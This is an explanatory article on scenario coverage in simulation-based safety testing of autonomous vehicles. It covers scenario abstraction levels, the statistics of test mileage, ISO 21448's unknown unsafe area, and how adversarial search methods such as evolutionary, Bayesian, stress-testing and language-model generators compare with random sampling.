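# Scenario coverage in simulation-based safety testing of autonomous vehicles

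## Testing an autonomous vehicle in simulation

Simulation-based testing runs an autonomous vehicle's driving software in a virtual world to check whether it drives safely. The developer builds a digital road, fills it with digital traffic and connects the software to it. Most tests are scenarios, which are short stretches of driving, each with a setting, some road users and a course of events. For example, a car swerves into the vehicle's lane, or a child steps out from behind a parked van. Scenarios have no agreed length, but *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical one at around ten seconds.

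Simulation lets testers repeat, in large numbers, situations that would be rare, expensive or deadly on a public road. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles by the time *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field. But traffic can produce an unlimited number of scenarios, so every developer tests only a selection. Scenario coverage measures how much of the range of possible scenarios those tests include.

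### From a sentence to a runnable scenario

A developer first has to decide where the vehicle is supposed to drive. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), the main international standard on this kind of safety, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". For a motorway system, these might be divided roads, speeds up to 130 km/h, and no snow.

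Cut-ins are common in such an ODD. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes one from the recordings of a production car. Another car overtakes on the left, moves into the right lane ahead of the recording car, and slows down. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle; the other vehicle is car A here.

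Testers can describe this event at four levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the functional, logical and concrete levels. The abstract level, which sits between functional and logical, followed in 2021, according to the history in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025). The numbers below are made up for illustration.

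| Level | Form | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | On a motorway, a car overtakes the ego vehicle, moves into its lane and brakes. |
| Abstract | Machine-readable relations between road users, and their order in time | A is in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle; later A is in the same lane and ahead; then A's speed falls. |
| Logical | Parameters, each with a range | Ego speed 80 to 130 km/h; A's speed relative to it −30 to +20 km/h; gap 5 to 60 m; lane change lasting 2 to 6 s; A's braking 0 to 8 m/s² |
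| Concrete | One value for every parameter | 108 km/h; 0 km/h; 15 m; 3 s; 6 m/s² |

The parameter ranges in a logical scenario come from recorded traffic, expert judgement or regulation. Neurohr and colleagues note that one car manufacturer derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from UN Regulation No. 157. A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution over each range, as well as conditions that relate parameters to each other, such as the rule that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes.

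A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and each one covers a small part of what a vehicle could encounter. A common scheme, which Riedmaier and colleagues use, sorts scenario parameters into five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. The five parameters of the cut-in all belong to the fourth layer. The template holds everything else constant, so a tester who tries every value in it still tests only one road surface, one kind of car and one kind of daylight.

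### Inside the closed loop

At the start of the run, the simulator places both cars on the road. It then repeats a cycle many times for each second of driving. First, it generates the readings that the ego vehicle's cameras, radar and laser scanners would produce in the current scene. The driving software processes these readings in the stages that Zhong and colleagues describe for a typical system: perception detects car A, prediction estimates where A is heading, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking commands. A physics model then moves the ego vehicle as commanded, while other models move the other road users. The simulator generates the next readings from the resulting scene. The loop is closed because the software's actions change its later inputs.

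In the concrete cut-in from the table, car A crosses the lane marking 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle while both are travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). At that moment, A starts braking at 6 m/s² until it stops. If the ego vehicle brakes just as hard but starts a little later, its stopping distance increases by 30 metres for each second of delay. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it stops 3 metres behind A. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it hits A at a speed difference of about 15 km/h.

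That delay is not in the scenario file. It depends on how soon perception detects A's lane change and how quickly planning responds, so the tester learns it by running the loop. This is why Neurohr and colleagues distinguish between two things that engineers had both been calling a concrete scenario. The first is the tester's specification before the run, which gives a starting scene but leaves open the choice of models for the vehicles. The second is the sequence of scenes the simulator produces once those models are fixed. Two versions of the driving software can produce different sequences from the same specification, and one may end in a crash. "Concrete scenario" here means the specification, including the values set for car A's manoeuvre.

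The other road users also need a way to react. Recordings are the easiest source of realistic traffic, but they show only how people responded to the car that was there at the time. Zhong and colleagues warn that such a simulation quickly becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from the recorded path. If the ego vehicle in the cut-in brakes early and hard, for instance, a recorded car behind it keeps its old speed and drives into it. That crash is an artefact of the replay, because a human driver would have slowed down. Testers therefore give the surrounding cars driver models that respond to the ego vehicle, so the test result depends partly on how well those models imitate people.

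The last step is to decide whether the vehicle passed. Menzel and colleagues explain that to turn a concrete scenario into a test case, the tester has to add the behaviour expected of the vehicle. A run fails if the vehicle does not behave as expected, and testers can set different expectations. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" to mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about. The run that ended with 3 metres to spare passes if the rule is "no collision" but may well fail if the rule sets a minimum distance.

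Testers learn little about the software from some crashes. If the gap is reduced to 5 metres, for example, the ego vehicle would have to start braking within 0.17 seconds to avoid A. Counting that collision as a failure makes the list of failures longer but not necessarily more useful.

### Why miles alone do not settle safety

The most direct evidence of safety would be a long record of real driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, calculated how long that record would have to be, using American human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

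Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability $F$ of a fatal failure, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is then $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $F$, a developer needs a clean record so long that a vehicle with rate $F$ would achieve it only one time in twenty:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

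The approximation works because $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ when $F$ is tiny, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, it gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles under the same model. Kalra and Paddock found that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a fatality rate of this size to within 20%. If the vehicles really were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Less serious events take far less driving to assess, since 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that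 the vehicles match the human rate of reported crashes. A developer can therefore learn about minor crashes from road testing fairly soon, but needs a further argument to draw conclusions about deadly crashes from that data.

A larger fleet would shorten the testing. On the same schedule, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But two difficulties remain at any fleet size. Collecting the evidence on public roads exposes the public to the risk being measured. The formula also treats all miles as alike, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues point out can be broken by software updates and changing surroundings. A developer who updates the software every few weeks ends up with a long driving record from versions no longer in use.

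The industry turned to chosen scenarios because of this cost and risk. Very little happens during most of a typical motorway journey. Even most cut-ins are harmless, because the other car leaves a large gap and is pulling away. Scenario-based testing, as Riedmaier and colleagues describe it, leaves out these uneventful situations to focus on those in which the vehicle might fail. People can pick these situations by hand or use an algorithm that searches for crashes.

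This saving makes risk harder to estimate. A car on an ordinary drive samples from the operational distribution, meaning that it encounters scenarios as often as they really occur, so its failures per mile are a direct estimate of its risk. A tester who runs 1,000 difficult cut-ins and sees 40 crashes cannot estimate that risk without knowing how often cut-ins like these happen.

Finding many faults may not make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. An engineer could repair many of these and barely reduce the risk, whereas random driving tends to find the faults that cause failures most often. In Zhao and colleagues' own models, neither method is better in all conditions.

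### The unknown unsafe area

Testing only chosen scenarios leaves others untested, and ISO 21448 supplies the usual vocabulary for this problem. The standard deals with vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway. The sensors and brakes all work as built, but the system is limited in what it can recognise, and a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes that weakness.

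The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) numbers the four resulting areas. ISO now uses the word "hazardous", but "unsafe" is also common.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a cut-in at 40 metres that the vehicle has passed | Area 2: the cut-in at 15 metres that ended in a crash |
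| **Unknown** | Area 4: cut-ins nobody has tried, which the vehicle would handle | Area 3: cut-ins nobody has tried, in which it would crash |

A scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when a tester finds a failure, and then to area 1 when an engineer repairs the fault. A careless repair can also move scenarios in the opposite direction. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the standard requires the developer to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and, before release, to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

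The coverage problem is that nobody can tell how large area 3 is. It is hard to search even within one template. Trying 20 values for each of the five cut-in parameters takes 3.2 million runs. At ten seconds each, that is about a year of simulated driving for one scenario type, and a sixth parameter, such as the wetness of the road, would make it twenty years. The grid could still miss a failure region, which is a connected patch of scenarios in which the vehicle fails. Twenty values between 5 and 60 metres are almost 3 metres apart, so a region narrower than that can lie between two neighbouring values. Passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee safety in the rest of the ODD. Formal verification, a mathematical proof of safety for every case, would provide that guarantee, but Riedmaier and colleagues judge that it does not yet scale to systems this complex.

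Other unknown scenarios lie outside every template. For example, car A might be towing a low, empty trailer that the sensors miss, making the real gap 5 metres shorter than the one the software measures. The logical scenario has no parameter for a trailer, so sampling from its ranges will never produce one. Such cases are still part of the scenario space, which is the set of all concrete scenarios that could occur in the ODD.

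In the standard's diagram, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A thousand unknown failures that would each occur once in a century of driving can matter less than one that occurs every week. When the parameters are continuous, even a small failure region contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so counting them cannot measure its size. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF is "safety of the intended functionality", the standard's title), found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and repair. The standard has no metric for the size of the hazardous set or the completeness of coverage. ISO began the working-draft stage of a second edition in July 2026.

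At the end of a test campaign, a developer has a list of failures, each of which moved into area 2 when it was found. What can the developer infer from that list about the failures still in area 3?

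## How adversarial search finds failures

In adversarial search, an algorithm uses the result of each run to choose a next scenario that is meant to make the vehicle do worse. This is done to find more failures than random sampling would. However, unlike scenarios drawn at random from a template, the chosen scenarios are not a representative sample of it, so their failures have to be interpreted differently when drawing conclusions about untested scenarios.

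### The search loop

Zhong and colleagues fitted 32 papers on scenario-based testing into one workflow, and most of the methods repeat the same loop. The algorithm picks a value for every parameter of the logical scenario. The simulator runs the resulting concrete scenario with the driving software connected. A scoring function then measures how close the vehicle came to failing, and the algorithm uses that score to pick the next values. The loop stops when the algorithm finds what the tester wanted or reaches its limit on runs.

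The search algorithm needs a score that ranks the runs that pass, because most early runs do, and a plain pass or fail would give the algorithm no basis for choosing one part of the template over another. The most common score is the minimum distance between the ego vehicle and anything else during the run. Another is time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and path. If car A is 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 5 m/s slower, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If both cars drive at the same speed, time to collision is undefined until A brakes, however small the gap.

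Other scores measure rule violations, such as how far the vehicle has strayed towards the wrong lane. Minimum distance is zero in every crash, so some testers add the speed at impact to tell a scrape from a serious collision. Testers can combine several measures in a weighted sum, or keep them separate and look for scenarios where the vehicle does badly on all of them.

In mathematical terms, let $X$ be the set of concrete scenarios in the template, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ one of them, and $f(x)$ the score of its run, with lower values closer to failure. The worst scenario in the template is

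$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} f(x).$$

A tester who wants a collection of failures looks for members of the set

$$X_{\text{fail}} = \{x \in X : f(x) \le c\},$$

where $c$ is the threshold for failure, such as a distance of zero. Nobody has a formula for $f$. Each value costs one simulation, so the algorithm has to work from a small number of them.

Zhong and colleagues separate three goals: finding the worst scenario, finding as many failures as possible, and finding the first failure in as few runs as possible. A method that does well on one can do badly on another. For instance, exploring a second failure region with milder crashes doesn't help an algorithm that is converging on the worst scenario, even though this would find more failures.

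### A cut-in search by hand

The cut-in from the previous section is simple enough to search by hand. Both cars travel at 108 km/h, and the search varies only the gap (5 to 60 metres) and car A's braking (4 to 8 m/s²). Suppose the ego vehicle starts braking 0.4 seconds after A and brakes as hard as A does, up to a limit of 6 m/s². The search algorithm receives only the score, which is the distance left between the cars once both have stopped.

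The tester can calculate that score by hand. If A brakes at 6 m/s² or less, the delay brings the ego vehicle 30 × 0.4 = 12 metres closer to A, so the score is the gap minus 12. If A brakes harder, at $b$ m/s², it stops in $450/b$ metres while the ego vehicle needs 87 metres to stop, so the score is the gap plus $450/b$ minus 87. In either case, a score of zero or less means a crash.

The evolutionary search below keeps the two most dangerous scenarios found so far, swaps values between them (crossover) and makes small changes to them (mutation).

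| Iteration | Gap | A's braking | Score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 28 m | Random |
| 1 | 30 m | 4.5 m/s² | 18 m | Random |
| 1 | 50 m | 7.5 m/s² | 23 m | Random |
| 2 | 30 m | 7.5 m/s² | 3 m | Crossover of the 18 m and 23 m runs |
| 2 | 50 m | 4.5 m/s² | 38 m | The same crossover, the other way round |
| 2 | 24 m | 4.5 m/s² | 12 m | Mutation of the 18 m run |
| 3 | 24 m | 7.5 m/s² | Crash | Crossover of the 3 m and 12 m runs |
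| 3 | 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | 8 m | Mutation of the 12 m run |
| 3 | 30 m | 7 m/s² | 7 m | Mutation of the 3 m run |

The ego vehicle hits the stationary car A at about 22 km/h. The gap was 24 metres, 9 metres more than in the earlier scenario that ended safely. The crash happens because A brakes harder than the ego vehicle can. A tester who kept A's braking at 6 m/s² and only shortened the gap would have seen no crash at gaps above 12 metres.

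In a fourth iteration, the algorithm would generate new scenarios from the crash and probably produce similar crashes, such as one with a gap of 23 metres or braking of 7.6 m/s². The number of failures would rise quickly, but the search would stay inside one failure region. That region extends to a gap of almost 31 metres at A's hardest braking, and the one crash in the table does not show where it ends.

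### Evolutionary and Bayesian search over a template

Full-scale evolutionary searches work the same way with longer lists of values. AV-Fuzzer, an influential example, gives each surrounding car a speed and a manoeuvre for every second of the run, and breeds from the scenarios in which cars came closest to the ego vehicle. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, kept this design but added an earlier stage. Their algorithm first looks for conflicts, which are cases where two vehicles reach the same spot within 3 seconds of each other. It scores a scenario by the number of conflicts in it. The scenario with the most conflicts goes on to a second stage, where the algorithm tries to turn them into crashes by maximising

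$$F = 2t_c - \overline{\Delta t} - \Delta t_{\min}.$$

Here $t_c$ is the 3-second limit, $\overline{\Delta t}$ is the average time between the two vehicles' arrivals over all conflicts in the scenario, and $\Delta t_{\min}$ is the shortest such time. The mutations target the conflict. For example, if the other car reaches the meeting point first, the algorithm slows it down just before that point.

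Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a straight road with two other cars. They ran each method three times, for 1,600 search steps each time. Their search found an average of 310 crashes, against 302 for AV-Fuzzer and 266 for MOSAT, another evolutionary method. When sorted by manoeuvre, its crashes fell into 11 types, against 5 for AV-Fuzzer and 9 for MOSAT. MOSAT found its first crash after 7 steps, while the other two took 12 or 13. Without the conflict stage, Chen and colleagues' search found 197 crashes, and only 123 when its mutations were also random, so most of the gain came from the traffic knowledge that people had built into the search.

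Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators, because it spends more computation on choosing each run. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For an untested scenario $x_*$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*.$$

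The vector $y$ holds the scores of the tested scenarios. The function $k$ measures how similar two scenarios are, and its value falls as their parameters move apart. $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of tested scenarios, and $k_*$ contains the similarities between $x_*$ and each tested scenario. The prediction has low uncertainty near a tested scenario but becomes little better than a guess as $x_*$ moves away from all of them.

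A second rule, the acquisition function, uses the predictions to choose which scenario to run next. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) compares two such functions. Probability of improvement selects the scenario most likely to be worse than the worst one so far, which tends to keep the search near failures it has already found. Thompson sampling draws one random curve that fits the results so far and runs the scenario that curve predicts will be worst. Because the possible curves differ most where data is scarce, Thompson sampling runs more scenarios in unexplored parts of the template.

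The researchers tested their own motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway with a slower car ahead. They varied both cars' speeds and the starting distance between them, and first ran a full grid of 1,331 combinations as a baseline. The vehicle left the road in 56 of these, and the planner could not compute any manoeuvre in 52. They then tried two scores, each with two acquisition functions, Thompson sampling and probability of improvement. They ran ten searches for each of the four combinations and allowed each search 150 simulation runs. The searches using Thompson sampling needed fewer than 100 runs on average to reach each kind of failure. With probability of improvement, five of the ten searches using one score and two of the ten using the other missed one kind of failure entirely.

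Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid. But a grid keeps running long after it has found both kinds of failure. Based on the grid's failure counts, testing random combinations would find both after about 37 runs on average, so the experiment does not show that the search beats chance. The searches also stopped once they had found one example of each kind, a rule that depended on the results of the finished grid. In a larger version with six parameters and 19,800 grid runs, one search needed 472 runs to find the rarer failure. Alternating between two scores made the search more reliable.

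In both experiments, people wrote the template, set the ranges, designed the score and defined failure, and the algorithm supplied only the values. People also kept the scenarios realistic. Chen and colleagues capped the speeds and prevented the simulated cars from making illegal moves, such as turning right out of the rightmost lane.

People can also take the template from the driving software itself. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the source code of Apollo's planner, which sorts traffic into 14 kinds of situation, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. The code allows 80 transitions between these situations, and they could test 30 of them on the available maps. They paired those 30 with 32 behaviours of a single other car to make 712 starting scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and speed. It scored each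 scenario by a weighted sum of the distance between the two cars, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre and the ego vehicle's angle to the lane.

SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests on Apollo 7.0 and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which the team traced by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In a nine-hour comparison, it found ten distinct bugs, while random testing found four. Versions with only the starting scenarios or only the evolutionary algorithm found seven each. The team patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared.

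In at least 407 of the 520 behaviours, the vehicle stood still indefinitely or failed to complete its task, for example by not stopping when ordered to, rather than colliding with something. In one case, Apollo recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the line at a stop sign. The planner then stopped handling the stop sign, so it never removed the virtual wall it had placed there, and the car stayed where it was. A search that counted only collisions would have recorded this run as a pass.

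### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far fix the whole scenario before the run begins, whereas adaptive stress testing makes a new choice at every time step. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on a prototype system for preventing mid-air aircraft collisions. Likelihood matters because no vehicle can avoid every crash in traffic, so engineers need to know which failures to expect as well as which are possible.

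*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. In its scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian starts to cross. At each step, the algorithm chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. This makes the search a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Here the agent is the environment, and the car is part of the world it acts on. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize its reward.

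Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, write the reward in a general form:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & s \in E \\ -\alpha - \beta\, D(r_v, r_p) & s \notin E,\ t \ge T \\ -M(a \mid s) & s \notin E,\ t < T \end{cases}$$

The state $s$ describes the scene at time $t$, $E$ is the set of failure states, and $T$ is the time limit. $D(r_v, r_p)$ is the distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 10,000 and 1,000. $M(a \mid s)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the action $a$ is. For a single quantity, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

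The agent loses 13,000 points if a run ends without a crash and with the pedestrian 3 metres away, but only a few points per step for odd behaviour. It therefore first learns to cause a crash, and then learns to cause one with less and less unusual behaviour.

The result is only approximately the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues score each step with $-\log(1+M)$, which penalizes one action two standard deviations from the average less than two actions one standard deviation away. But under their pedestrian model, a normal distribution, the two smaller deviations are more probable. The model also assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking as they were, whatever the car does.

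Koren and colleagues tested a simple driver model that ignores pedestrians until they step into the road, which they acknowledge is unsafe. They compared two ways of training the agent. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found a more likely crash than a tree search in all three crosswalk set-ups. In the first set-up, it used 800,000 simulator steps and the tree search used 491 million, but the tree search total covers 100 repetitions. In the second, a single tree search took only about 18,500 steps. They did not compare either method with random sampling.

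In two of the three set-ups, the pedestrian was to blame for the crash. Corso and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures found with the plain reward involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. They tried two fixes. One counts a crash as a failure only if the car broke a set of formal rules for safe driving. The other gives the agent a higher reward for failures whose paths differ from earlier ones. With the second fix, a car was at fault in 10 of the 25 failures.

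In adaptive stress testing, the algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that leads to failure, using a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model of normal behaviour supplied by the tester. The probability model also sets the limit on realism. The early version needed a new search for every starting position, a requirement that Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to remove in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. An alternative is evolutionary search, used by AV-Fuzzer, which found a broader range of critical violations than adaptive stress testing did, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025). Adaptive stress testing finds likely paths to a crash, but estimating the crash rate takes other methods, such as importance sampling.

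### Learned traffic and language models

A template limits a search to the events that its author thought of. Newer methods hand part of the authorship to a trained model. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, describe the change mathematically. Instead of searching for one scenario $\xi$, the developer tunes a generator $q_\phi$, a model with parameters $\phi$ that produces scenarios:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q_\phi}\big[L(\theta; \xi)\big].$$

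$L(\theta; \xi)$ is the loss of a driving system with parameters $\theta$ in scenario $\xi$, and higher values mean worse driving. The formula's solution is a generator whose scenarios produce a high loss on average.

Some generators, such as TrafficGen, learn from recorded traffic and produce new scenes that resemble it. According to Do and colleagues, these models are designed for realism rather than for finding a particular vehicle's weaknesses. Language models add general knowledge about how accidents happen, and testers can direct them in plain language.

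*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which starts from a description of a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner. A person also supplies a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 typical pre-crash situations. A language model retrieves the relevant entries and adds one road user who creates a danger, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. It then fills in a program template that the simulator can run.

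The second stage changes the traffic around this danger. ScenGE records ten background cars, selects the four whose movements matter most to the ego vehicle and the dangerous road user, and adjusts 60% of each one's path. The adjustment moves a car closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight, and penalises jerky motion to keep the paths drivable. During the test, these cars replay their new paths without reacting to the ego vehicle, so they can cause the same artefacts as recorded traffic.

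Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios with each method and ran them against three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The programs crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios. The reported improvement of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE's crash rate and the average of five other methods. The difference is only 6.9 points for the best of those methods, ChatScene, which also uses a language model. The three programs were weak drivers, since even the least effective method made them crash in 40% of its scenarios. LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model, did better, with its driving score falling from 87.7 on harmless routes to 80.4.

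To check realism, Liu and colleagues showed videos of the scenarios to 30 licensed drivers, who rated their plausibility at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The team also tested realism by staging two of the scenarios 15 times each with a real test vehicle on a closed road. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid a scooter in 9.

SPHINX builds new test scenarios from the driving system's mistakes. It runs the system and checks each video frame for three warning signs: the system relied on irrelevant parts of the image, its choice of command was uncertain, or its commands jumped from one frame to the next. A model that can interpret images then labels the driving in the suspicious stretches reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis. In one run, for instance, the system had a wrong-way car in view but held its speed and hardly steered until the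 last frame, when it braked fully. A language model turns the diagnosis into scenarios that provoke the same mistake, and the developer retrains the system on them.

SPHINX supplies the driving system, the warning signs and three filters for realism. A scenario must run in the simulator, obey physics and contain only traffic that follows the rules, so that a crash can be blamed on the system under test. The last filter is hard to reconcile with the evaluation, where wrong-way drivers are one of the five categories.

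Do and colleagues retrained four driving systems and measured how often each completed a difficult scenario without an infraction. The systems averaged between 22% and 37% before retraining. Their averages rose to between 42% and 54% after retraining on scenarios from ChatScene, between 58% and 70% with LLM-Attacker (another language-model method), and between 86% and 93% with SPHINX. The test set pooled scenarios from all three methods, so each retrained system was tested partly on the kind of scenario it had trained on. Do and colleagues do not report the number of test scenarios. The percentages measure how well the systems improved after retraining, not how many failures each method finds in a given number of runs.

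## Does adversarial search find failures that people would miss?

Adversarial searches report hundreds of failures, but many are repeats, and many of the crashes are not the vehicle's fault. It is hard to say whether people would have found the remaining failures, because researchers usually compare their searches with other algorithms or with random sampling, and hardly ever with people. If test engineers could have listed most of the failures themselves, starting with a car that cuts in close and brakes hard, then the searches save labour but reveal little that people did not already suspect.

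### How a search gets stuck on one failure

Every search over a template starts from choices that a person has made. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that testers generally choose the parameters themselves rather than deriving them from crash records. An engineer who writes a cut-in template with gaps down to 5 metres and braking up to 8 m/s² already suspects that short gaps and hard braking are dangerous.

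The score narrows the search further. Suppose a template contains two failure regions: region A fills 5% of it and region B fills 0.01%. In 10,000 runs drawn uniformly at random, a tester would expect about 500 failures in A and one in B. The probability of missing B altogether is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose an evolutionary search spends its first 1,000 runs at random and the other 9,000 on variations of the worst results. The random runs will contain about 50 crashes in A and will miss B with a probability of 0.90. The algorithm then varies the crashes in A. It may already have found a near miss right beside B, but it discards that result because a near miss ranks below a crash. The search can find 1,000 failures of one type without ever running a scenario in B. The tester ends up with twice as many failures as random sampling would have given, but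 a smaller chance of finding B.

Without region A, the same search would do much better, because the near misses around B would be the worst results available and the algorithm would follow them to B. If they covered 1% of the template, the first 1,000 runs would include about ten of them, whereas random sampling needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting B. Search therefore works best when a small failure region has a wide border of near misses and no larger region draws the search away. Some weaknesses have no such border. For example, if the sensors do not register an object at all, the vehicle drives normally until it hits the object, with no warning in the score.

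### Searches compared with random sampling

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of concentration in two prototype emergency braking systems. The scenario parameters came from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates car safety. The scenarios included up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, one crossing from each side. The study sorted the crashes into five types: a collision with the vehicle ahead, and a front or side collision with each pedestrian.

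The researchers compared three ways of choosing about 1,000 tests: a genetic algorithm guided by time to collision, random sampling, and combinatorial testing, which builds a list of tests in which every pair of parameter values occurs at least once. They repeated the first two ten times each. The averages below come from their counts.

| Method | System 1: failures | System 1: crash types found | System 2: failures | System 2: crash types found |
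|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (average of 10) | 198 | 3.3 of 5 | 397 | 3.4 of 5 |
| Random sampling (average of 10) | 39 | 2.8 of 5 | 34 | 3.1 of 5 |
| All pairs (one list) | 36 | 4 of 5 | 77 | 5 of 5 |

On the first system, the search caused five times as many failures as random sampling but found only slightly more types. Klück and colleagues explain that the search concentrated on the pedestrian coming from the right because that pedestrian was easier to hit, sometimes because parked cars hid them. On the second system, the ten searches produced 3,967 failures, but none was a front collision with the other pedestrian. The all-pairs list produced one such collision. That could be luck, but a longer list of 21,418 tests, covering every combination of three values, produced 286.

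Random sampling also missed that crash type, so the experiment is evidence for systematic lists over both alternatives. Its measure is coarse, though, because one crash type can have several causes.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured how much of the failing area a search reaches. They tested an industrial parking system in a scenario where a hidden pedestrian walks into the car's path, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian set off. They first located the failures by running a grid of 15,625 simulations, which took about 43 hours. They then ran an evolutionary algorithm and random sampling ten times each, with 2,000 simulations each time. For every failing point in the grid, they measured the distance to the nearest failure each method had found.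 Random sampling covered the failing area better than the evolutionary algorithm under the broadest of three definitions of failure, and equally well under the two stricter ones.

This is partly because the algorithm scores each scenario on the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest point, and favors scenarios that no other scenario beats on both. A near miss at 2 m/s ranks below an equally close one at 3 m/s. The search therefore converges on a thin line of extreme cases and leaves most of the failing area unexplored. However, a template with three parameters also suits random sampling, because 2,000 runs are equivalent to a grid with about 12 values per parameter, compared with only about 2 in a template with ten parameters.

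Search did better in other experiments. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo with a genetic algorithm that caused twice as many collisions as random sampling on the same budget. The failures it found also differed more from one another on average, although both methods' failures fell in similar ranges of the two scores examined. *Dynasto* (2026) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, and adding a search over the starting conditions revealed about 22% more groups of similar failures. But choosing those conditions with a genetic algorithm revealed only slightly more groups than choosing them at random, and the difference was not statistically significant.

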